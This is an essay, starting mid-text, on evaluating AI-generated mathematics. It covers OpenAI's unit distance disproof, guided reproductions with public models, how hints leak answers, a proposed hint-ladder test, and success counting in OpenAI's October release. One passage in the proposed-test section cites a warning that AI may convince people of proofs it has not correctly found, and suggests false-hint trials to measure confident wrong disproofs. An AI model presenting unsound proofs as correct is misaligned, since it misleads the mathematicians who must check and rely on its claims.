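- **Human-guided reproduction**: someone obtains the result from a different model, usually a public one, by supplying hints or direction. A success shows that the public model can carry out the argument, but not that it would have found the argument by itself.

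OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a good case for comparing these checks because mathematicians have rechecked the proof and at least two groups have tried to get public models to produce the argument.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n.

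Erdős found that shrinking the grid gives more. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains the trick with the number 25, which equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². If neighboring grid points are 1/5 apart, a point is one unit away not only from the points five steps along a row or column, but also from those three steps one way and four the other. That makes 12 points instead of four. Well-chosen larger numbers give more still, and for n points the total grows like

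n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent sinks back toward 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has an exponent that stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

The AI proof shows that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points in the plane contain at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper bound, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3, so the exact exponent is still unknown.

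Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to a number field, a system of numbers in which one can add, multiply and divide. Its degree is 2, because two fractions are enough to specify each number in it. The new construction uses a sequence of number fields whose degrees grow without limit, but it uses the same set of ordinary prime numbers for all of them.

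A mathematician who wanted to generalize the grid would more naturally pick one other number field and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that this fails because the calculation gives Erdős's bound again for every field. The calculation therefore gives no reason to think that changing the field could help.

### What OpenAI disclosed

In its announcement of May 20, OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company had tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. It published the proof, an abridged version of the model's chain of thought (the text a model writes while working) and a chart of success rates with different amounts of computing, but it did not release the model. The announcement does not give the number of problems in the collection or the number of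 attempts.

Rechecking the disproof of the unit distance conjecture went quickly. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to read it, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a shorter proof and their reflections. They state that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, writes that it did not take him long to convince himself the solution was correct. Another, Victor Wang, thinks the checking might have been harder if the simplified argument had been a bit longer, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.

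Only OpenAI has been able to rerun the system. According to Understanding AI, the company's chart shows that the model solves the problem in about half of its runs at the largest budget. This is evidence that the proof was not a fluke, though it comes from OpenAI itself. An outsider with the same model and budget would therefore fail in about half of attempts.

The abridged chain of thought gives some evidence about where the ideas came from. Arul Shankar, who read it for the companion paper, reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model tried many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Nothing in the published excerpts suggests that a person proposed this, but readers can't rule it out because the record is abridged.

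In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) writes that the result challenges norms of mathematics, including keeping research open to everyone. Evaluators who don't have access to the original model can only try another one.

### Two attempts with public models

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to disprove the conjecture. Understanding AI describes his help as "a small hint". The writer Erik Hoel read the whole transcript and, in *Dumbo Could Already Fly* (The Intrinsic Perspective), reports essentially three pieces of guidance: Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them.

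The other attempt came from Google. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, describe a harness that they ran on the problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access, after OpenAI's result was public. Colosseum works in stages:

1. Many calls to the model propose strategies in parallel, and other calls look for flaws in each one.
2. Further calls merge small random groups of strategies, with the criticisms still attached, until one combined strategy remains.
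3. A "readiness gate" decides whether the strategy is definite enough to divide into sections. If it isn't, exploration continues.
4. The model proves the sections separately, and a verifier reads the assembled proof as a whole. Depending on what it finds, the harness repairs the proof or goes back to exploring.

The system saves partial results and records of failed approaches in a shared directory for later rounds. The unit distance run went through 15 rounds of exploration and produced a 22-page draft. Lin and colleagues report that it arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution and pursued an explicit value for the extra exponent. They call this an independent rediscovery but do not report that anyone verified the draft as a complete proof. The run is therefore good evidence that the system found the main idea, but weaker evidence that it could finish the argument.

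Neither model is likely to have learned the disproof in training, because both were in use before May 20. First Proof's organizers had tried their problems on Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. In a blog post of May 8, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes how ChatGPT produced "a piece of PhD-level research" on a different problem in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. So ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not always need expert guidance to do research, but Ma's conversation doesn't show whether it needed guidance for this result, because he guided it from the start.

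### What the people contributed

In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that all had to be met before a mathematician could find the construction. These conditions make it easier to see what the people contributed in each attempt.

| Requirement | Ma and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Google's Colosseum run |
|---|---|---|
| Spend significant time on the problem | Ma chose the problem | The team chose the problem, and the harness persisted for 15 rounds |
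| Seriously try to disprove the conjecture | Ma told the model that a disproof was known | The case study does not give the wording of the question |
| Believe that other number fields are worth exploring | The model proposed several ideas, and Ma picked one to expand | The harness selected the strategy |
| Know enough class field theory to finish | The model | The model |

In both attempts, the specialist knowledge came from the model. The people mainly supplied a reason to look, which had long been missing. Melanie Matchett Wood makes a similar point about human experts in the companion paper. She believes the right people would have found a counterexample if they had gathered a month earlier to look for one and spent as long on it as they later spent on the AI's solution. But without the AI's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble them.

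At a colleague's suggestion, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly tried, without success, to build a counterexample from number fields. He considered only fields of bounded degree, because letting the degree grow is "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He was therefore looking for a counterexample in the right branch of mathematics, but did not know that one existed. If Ma's chosen idea did not already include growing degrees, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied a step that had deterred an expert.

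Proving that a construction works is also a separate ability from finding it. In another of Lin and colleagues' case studies, the computer scientist Donald Knuth's problem is to divide the links of a certain network into three round trips that each visit every point once. A different AI system had found a simple construction for networks whose size parameter is even, and a computer had confirmed it up to size 2,000. Colosseum then produced a 46-page draft proof that the construction works for all even sizes. Even if the proof is correct, credit for the construction belongs to the other system.

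### How hints give away the answer

A hint can be short and still contain most of what made a problem hard. Gowers, who was also one of the companion paper's authors, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits (yes-or-no choices) and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

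2^k + t

The first term is there because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possible series of them. Each extra bit of guidance therefore roughly halves the remaining search.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. He argues that this hint is worth more than one bit, even though it answers a yes-or-no question, because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. Suppose that experts gave the conjecture a 95% chance of being true and divided their effort to match, so that 5% went into looking for counterexamples. The hint would let them put all their effort there, which is 20 times as much, so it would be worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

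Guidance can leak information in several ways:

- **The existence of a solution.** Someone who knows that a problem has a solution can justify many more attempts. Google's team had good reason to continue for 15 rounds, whereas a team working on an open problem might have stopped after three.
- **The direction.** Ma's statement that a disproof was known revealed both that a solution existed and that the conjecture was false.
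- **The field.** Most researchers in discrete geometry would not expect to need class field theory, so naming it removes a large part of the search.
- **The choice among ideas.** If a model proposes eight ideas and only one can work, picking that one is worth three bits, even if the person adds no mathematics. Hoel says that Ma's prompts could easily be automated, with the model told to pursue each idea in turn. That would remove this leak but could cost up to eight times as much.
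- **Reactions.** Ten replies of "go on" or "try something else" can steer a model among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes.
- **The published proof.** A model with web access may simply find it, so readers of a transcript have to check what the model looked up.

The wording of a task can reveal information before anyone types a hint. The Lean project's website includes the disproof among its public problems, in a task that Kim Morrison submitted under the title *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. Both the title and the theorem's name reveal that the conjecture is false. The task can still test whether a system can write a known proof in Lean, but a success would be little evidence that the system could discover the disproof itself. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this problem in FrontierMath Erdős by accepting either a proof or a disproof of every conjecture.

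Gowers's third hint, which Sawin suggested in more technical terms, contains much more of the solution. The hint is to try number fields of increasing degree but work with primes of bounded size. Sawin still doubted that it would reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. A model that succeeded after this hint would have shown considerable technical skill, but the hint would have given it the step that Tsimerman avoided.

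### What the guided success means for OpenAI's claim

Hoel uses Ma's result to question whether the unreleased model was much of an advance. He argues that if a public model needed only to be told that the problem had been solved, the new model's contribution was to solve it without being told. He wants companies to test whether older models can make the same discoveries, since a success may come from a long search over neglected problems rather than from a better model. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier.

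Hoel is right that the announcement lacked a comparison with older models. Adamczewski and Bloom make the same complaint about announced AI results in general, because without such comparisons nobody knows when models first became able to prove them. But Ma's conversation does not provide one, because Ma's model was given the direction, while OpenAI says that its model worked autonomously. A proper comparison would give both models the same prompt and budget and count their successes.

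Brown's reply is compatible with Hoel's facts. If being told the direction alone made a 20-fold difference, a model that finds the disproof in half of its runs without that hint may be far more useful than one that needs it. Nobody can give the hint for an open problem, because nobody knows the answer.

### What a failed attempt means

A failure to reproduce a result is even harder to interpret than a guided success, because the public model may be unable to do the mathematics, or the person may have prompted it badly, given it too little time or stopped too early.

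Lin and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro show how much the surrounding software can matter. They used TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from papers at leading conferences in theoretical computer science. When prompted directly, the model proved 30.3% of the theorems, according to an automated grader that could consult the published proofs. The same model reached 54.0% in Colosseum. Someone who tried only the direct prompt would have underestimated how many of the theorems the model could prove.

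Adamczewski and Bloom report that on OEIS Open, a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, neither a more elaborate agent nor a searchable library of papers improved on a basic agent with minimal tools. So when an attempt with a simple setup fails, the setup is not always the reason.

Outsiders may also fail to reproduce a result because they run the model too few times. If a model succeeds in 5% of its runs, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Few outsiders will pay for that many long runs on one problem, and people who give up after a few failures rarely publish those failures.

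### OpenAI's attempt to automate its own guidance

In February, OpenAI had to show that its staff's help with First Proof's problems had not been essential. When it revised its submission on February 20, it added an appendix of prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models".

If fixed prompts can replace the staff, the guidance becomes part of a harness that anyone can inspect. How much they can replace depends on the kind of help. Outsiders can use a fixed prompt to request more detail throughout a proof, but not to single out the step that worried an expert. They can also use one to send the model back to its most promising strategy, but the model then has to identify that strategy itself. If the model succeeded without the staff's judgment, that would show the judgment was unnecessary, not just minor.

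The Stack reported one trial of the technique. Even if it succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 100%, by the same Wilson interval as in First Proof's results. The official solutions had also been public for a week by then, so a convincing trial would have needed to block web access. A better test would have covered all ten problems, including those that the model had not solved even with the staff's help.

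### Later results and what outsiders can rerun

A rerun is possible when a company releases both the model and the prompt. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed the release of its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found it. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected whenever one link is removed, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. OpenAI also released the prompt, so anyone who can pay for the run can test whether the same system finds the proof again, as long as it can't look up the published one.

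OpenAI's August results are easier to check than to reproduce. Lin and colleagues note that all ten came with a Lean certificate, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) adds walkthroughs of the reasoning. The walkthroughs help readers understand where the ideas came from, but they also make a later guided reproduction less informative, because anyone who has read one knows the approach and may unintentionally reveal parts of it to the model.

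Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an unreleased model produced the October results, almost all of them with a single agent and a single prompt. Outsiders can't check the claim about single prompts until they have both the prompts and the model. With both, a rerun would be simple, because nobody would have to reconstruct a long conversation.

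### Experiments in which nobody can leak the answer

Guided experiments are more informative when the person giving the hints does not know the solution. First Proof designed such an experiment for the summer of 2026. Abouzaid and colleagues announced that they would release two problems on June 17 and the solutions a week later, with several more problems to follow. Participants could use any AI system and help it as much as they liked. The organizers asked them for a complete transcript, including all human involvement, and a record of the tokens or money spent.

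During that week, participants knew that each problem had a solution, but their hints had to come from their own expertise. The transcripts would supply the record that OpenAI's February submission lacked. However, the organizers did not plan to verify correctness or autonomy. A transcript also can't show what a participant worked out on paper or in another chat window, and participants could choose not to submit failed attempts.

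Epoch AI has proposed going further with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems with no known solutions. At the launch in July, it said it hoped to run "elicitation experiments", which test how much better a model does with different prompts or software. One idea was to copy the techniques behind recent AI discoveries in mathematics. Epoch AI planned to share the results and any useful code.

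An experiment on open problems would test whether the method behind an earlier result works elsewhere, rather than reproduce that result. No hint could contain the answer, because nobody would know it yet. A success would also count as new mathematics, but failures would be hard to interpret, as in any test of this kind.

### A proposal for a fairer test

A fair test of whether a public model could have found an announced result would vary the hints systematically. The design below is a proposal, not an established protocol. It uses a ladder of fixed prompts, illustrated here with the unit distance problem:

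| Level | Information in the prompt | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question in neutral words, with either answer allowed | The model can find the result once someone chooses the problem |
| 1 | Someone has settled the question | The model can find it with a reason to persist |
| 2 | The conjecture is false | It can find the construction when it knows the direction |
| 3 | Other number fields can replace the one behind Erdős's grid | It can find the right sequence of fields |
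| 4 | Sawin's hint about increasing degree | It can complete the proof from the main idea |
| 5 | An outline of the published proof | It can fill in the details |

The testers would write all the prompts in advance, start every run in a new conversation with the same budget, and send the model nothing after the first prompt. Referees would grade the proofs without knowing the level, and the testers would publish every transcript, including the failures. Running several generations of models on the same ladder would provide the comparison Hoel asks for.

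The models would have to be trained only on data from before May 20, 2026, and run without internet access. They could still consult the literature, as in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, where the agent works offline with a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

Suppose that a public model fails all 20 runs at level 0, the control, but succeeds in 10 of 20 at level 2. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 20 runs from 0% to about 16%, so the testers could conclude that knowing the direction made a large difference. If the budgets were comparable, they could also conclude that the model's success rate at level 0 was well below the 50% that OpenAI reported for its own model. If the public model succeeded in eight of the 20 runs at level 0, Hoel's suspicion that the discovery was mainly a matter of asking would look much stronger.

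The test should also include false hints. Testers could tell a model that a true but unpublished theorem has a known counterexample, then count how often the model returns a confident disproof. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. A hint that a solution exists might make this problem worse, because the model may be less likely to report failure.

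Even level 0 benefits from hindsight, since the testers have picked a problem that they know AI can solve. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. To imitate this, testers could include the unit distance problem in a list of open problems and give the model the same budget for each. With 68 problems, as in FrontierMath Erdős, and $300 for each, one pass would cost at most $20,400 and twenty passes at most $408,000. If the model works on each problem separately and never sees the list, testers interested only in the unit distance problem could save most of that by running it alone with the same prompt.

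## How should successes be counted when a laboratory chooses what to report?

OpenAI announced ten results in August without giving a count of failures, so readers could not work out a success rate. In October the company published hundreds of results and gave a rough total of the problems it had tried.

### What a list of solved problems leaves out

To calculate a success rate from a list of successes, a reader needs to know how many problems the laboratory attempted, how many times it attempted each one, and how it chose what to publish.

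Successes should be counted as a share of the problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the October figures as 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or about 9%.

The meaning of that 9% depends on the number of attempts per problem. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 4,000 problems in a single run. One run per problem would produce about 80 solutions, while five would produce about 384, because the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A reported rate of 9% could therefore come from a model that succeeds about once in eleven runs, or from a much weaker one that the laboratory ran five times on each problem.

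A laboratory's choice of what to report can raise or lower its count of successes. Suppose a model solves 100 problems and makes some progress on another 300. The laboratory can announce 100 solutions or 400 results. It can also publish only its solutions to the ten problems that specialists had spent longest trying to solve. Each announcement would be accurate, but a reader who saw only one could not work out the other two counts.

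### The ten August results

OpenAI said that the ten problems it solved in August had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison notes that it used an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. The lack of earlier progress shows that the ten problems were hard, but it does not help readers estimate how many equally hard problems the model failed to solve.

In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success but did not say how many. Brown added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could have used far more computing power.

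According to a rumor, OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems. In a Mastodon post of September 2, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated the figure from a blog, which attributed it to "word on the math streets of SF". The blog's report names no source, and OpenAI is not known to have confirmed the figure.

If OpenAI had attempted 500 problems, the ten published results would be 2% of them. If it had also spent up to $2,000 on each failure, as it did on each success, the cost per published result would be up to $100,000. The share of problems solved could still be higher than 2%, because the model may have solved others that OpenAI considered too minor to announce.

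### The release of October 6

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced the October results and placed the papers in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The 722 papers are organized into groups, with an average of almost two papers per group. One group in the catalog that Fortnow (2026) compiled in *OpenAI Math Collection* covers the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. That group includes one paper on the conjecture itself and others on the difficulty of particular network problems.

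Counting papers would therefore make the release look almost twice as large. But some groups combine two named conjectures, such as the Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger conjectures. If OpenAI counted the two conjectures in such a group as separate problems among the 4,000, dividing 372 by 4,000 understates the success rate.

By OpenAI's classification, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math*, 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions in special cases. They also report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The success rate depends heavily on which of these a reader counts:

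| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |
| Full solution with a complete Lean proof | Between about 18 and 156 | 0.5–3.9% |

The last row is a range because the published shares do not show how far the two categories overlap.

About a tenth of the problems are in neither of OpenAI's two categories. Some important results would be hard to place in either. One paper shows that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colors. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum is now known to be six or seven. This is real progress on a famous problem, but it doesn't solve it.

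A count also gives every group the same weight. One group contains a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Another concerns a strategy for completing a six-square shape called Snaky in a game like tic-tac-toe. Leech and colleagues therefore also measure importance. The apparent proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list ranked by AI systems, or 18%, which is about twice the overall rate. The list has a known length, but its ranking reflects the AI systems' judgment, and the model may not have attempted all 500 problems.

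### Computing power and reasoning records

OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

That average covers only the reported results. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it would have used about 32 hours per reported result and 51 per full solution. The true figures could be higher, since a model that finds no proof may keep working until it reaches its limit.

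The average can also hide cases that took much longer. OpenAI notes in the repository that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

OpenAI states that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Dent (2026) repeats this in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. This doesn't establish how many attempts were made, because a proof that appeared on the fifth run, after four failures with the same prompt, would also fit the description.

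OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, including the one on the Unique Games Conjecture. Leech and colleagues report that prompts are available only for the same ten. Outsiders therefore have this information for fewer than 3% of the results, and they have no reason to assume that those ten are typical.

### Withdrawals, repairs and later checks

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three papers less than a day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three dealt with Weil classes, which mathematicians use as test cases for the Hodge conjecture. Leech and colleagues consider the repairs to fourteen other papers normal for mathematics at this level.

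These 17 papers are 2.4% of the release. This is a minimum error rate, since it includes only mistakes found within four days.

The three withdrawals also show that the 722 papers are not separate tests. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three had a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the whole argument would have an 86% chance.

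Some of the results have since gained support. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies OpenAI's earlier, weaker result about the zeta function. That result already had its own Lean proof, so it now has two computer-checked proofs.

The Lean coverage is harder to update because it is unclear whether Kevin Buzzard's count of 290 results with Lean code refers to problems or papers. If he was counting problems, the share with Lean code has risen from 42% to 78%. But 290 is also 40% of the 722 papers, so the apparent increase may only reflect a different unit. Buzzard also found that about 38 of the 290 lacked the main theorem. This partly addresses a gap that Leech and colleagues noted on October 10, when they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

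### The earlier figure of 45%

Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with a 45% rate that OpenAI announced earlier. OpenAI did not mention the 45% in its October announcement, and no published breakdown of it is known. Without the list of problems and the definition of success behind the 45%, nobody outside the company can explain the difference with confidence.

The two figures cannot describe the same list under the same rules, because 45% of 4,000 problems would be 1,800 solutions. They could both be accurate if any of the following applied:

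- OpenAI calculated 45% from a smaller selection. If all 372 reported successes had come from the same 827 problems, for example, the rate on those problems would be 45%.
- The model had more attempts. If it had a 9.3% chance on every problem in each run, six runs would give it a 44% chance of at least one success.
- The earlier count included partial results, or proofs that OpenAI later rejected.

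There is no direct evidence for any of these possibilities. The fall from 45% to 9% is a good reason to disregard any percentage reported without its list of problems, but it is not evidence that the model became worse or that the first figure was false.

### The advisory group's recommendations

By September, OpenAI had announced that it had many new results, without giving details. It approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they and the company agreed to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organizers. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. The group's members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

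AGMAI asked mathematicians how laboratories should release results and received more than 600 replies. A "clear plurality" supported the recommendations it published on September 29 in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The respondents chose to reply, so they may not represent mathematicians in general.

The document opens with a request that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The remaining recommendations are for laboratories that continue anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, the group set out detailed rules. The table compares them with what OpenAI did a week later:

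| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Search the literature and cite the origin of each idea | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write proofs in the style of ordinary papers | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
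| Name the model and give the prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost for each result | Described an unnamed internal model, gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimated the computing power |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state each one's status | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more to follow |
| Explain how problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems |
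| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice, and the release is more informative than the one in August. The largest gap is in the information about individual results. The group asked for prompts and a reasoning summary for every result, but OpenAI supplied them for ten of the 372.

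Reporting the total of 4,000 problems keeps readers from assuming that the model solves most of what it tries. But the group had asked about failures of comparable difficulty. A model that solves 9% of a list might solve half of the easier problems and almost none of the famous ones, or it might do about equally well on both. Readers would need the results for each problem to tell which.

A laboratory may not want to reveal its list of problems before a run, since that would tell competitors what it is working on. It could instead post an encrypted list, as First Proof did with its proofs, and release the key with the results. It would report the number of runs, the budget and the outcome for each one. Readers could confirm that it had not dropped any failures, and they could count the lists to check that it had not posted several and opened only the best.

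OpenAI says it has refused to stop testing because evaluating internal models helps it develop tools for science faster. It also says it is working to release the model responsibly. Until it does, outsiders depend on OpenAI's figures. A release would remove much of the counting problem, because outsiders could then choose their own problems and record every failure.

### Releasing quickly or waiting

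AGMAI's first principle is that a laboratory with significant results should release them responsibly "as soon as possible". OpenAI argues that publication enables further progress. Leech and colleagues report that at least one later paper had built on the zeta function result by October 10.

Publishing quickly matters most once a laboratory has said it has unpublished results. A doctoral student who hears that a company has solved hundreds of unnamed problems can't tell whether the problem they plan to spend the next year on is among them. A delay does much less harm to other people if nobody has announced anything.

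The case for waiting is based on the quality of the papers. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) criticized recent releases of AI results for "abject levels of scholarship" and minimal effort at presentation. He wrote this two weeks before the October release, but OpenAI's promise of better citations and exposition next time suggests that the October papers had the same weaknesses. Mathematicians also expect a paper's authors to understand its argument and to have verified it themselves. A company that followed that norm would have to hold back any proof that none of its staff understood.

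The open letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* goes further, warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. More than two dozen Fields medalists signed it, and Hairer says nearly 8,000 mathematicians have endorsed it. A more careful release would not be enough for people who hold this view.

As a compromise, AGMAI asks for work that a machine can do quickly. The laboratory should use its own models to search the literature and rewrite the proofs before publication. It may leave out a Lean proof if writing one would cause an unacceptable delay, provided it says so clearly. Human understanding can come later, with the laboratory's financial support.

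OpenAI left almost no time for anyone to read some of the papers before releasing them. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated October 6, the day of the release. A few more weeks would have allowed experts to examine the most important arguments, but probably not all 722 papers.

### Who does the checking

First Proof's June referees each reviewed about three or four proofs in two days. At that pace, two reports on each of the 722 papers would take more than 800 working days. The real figure would be much higher, because First Proof's solutions were at most 12 pages long, whereas OpenAI's zeta function paper has 199 pages. Lean reduces this work for the results it covers but does not remove it.

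First Proof recruited and paid its referees. When a laboratory releases many solutions at once, most of the burden of checking them falls on mathematicians who did not ask for it and on the universities that pay them. AGMAI refers to "substantial negative externalities", which are burdens that a company's actions impose on others. Responding to Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi observed that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help meet academic standards.

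Specialists can decline to check a result, but then nobody in their field can safely build on it. Those who do check may receive little credit, because mathematics has mainly rewarded the first person to prove a theorem. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, describes turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution and recommends that departments recognize such work in hiring and promotion. The participants acknowledge that the changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

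They also want authors to remain responsible for the claims in their papers, even if Lean or an AI checker has accepted them. OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", so readers who want to use one of those results must check it themselves or find someone who has. The company has promised money for events about major results, but did not offer in its announcement to pay referees to check the rest.
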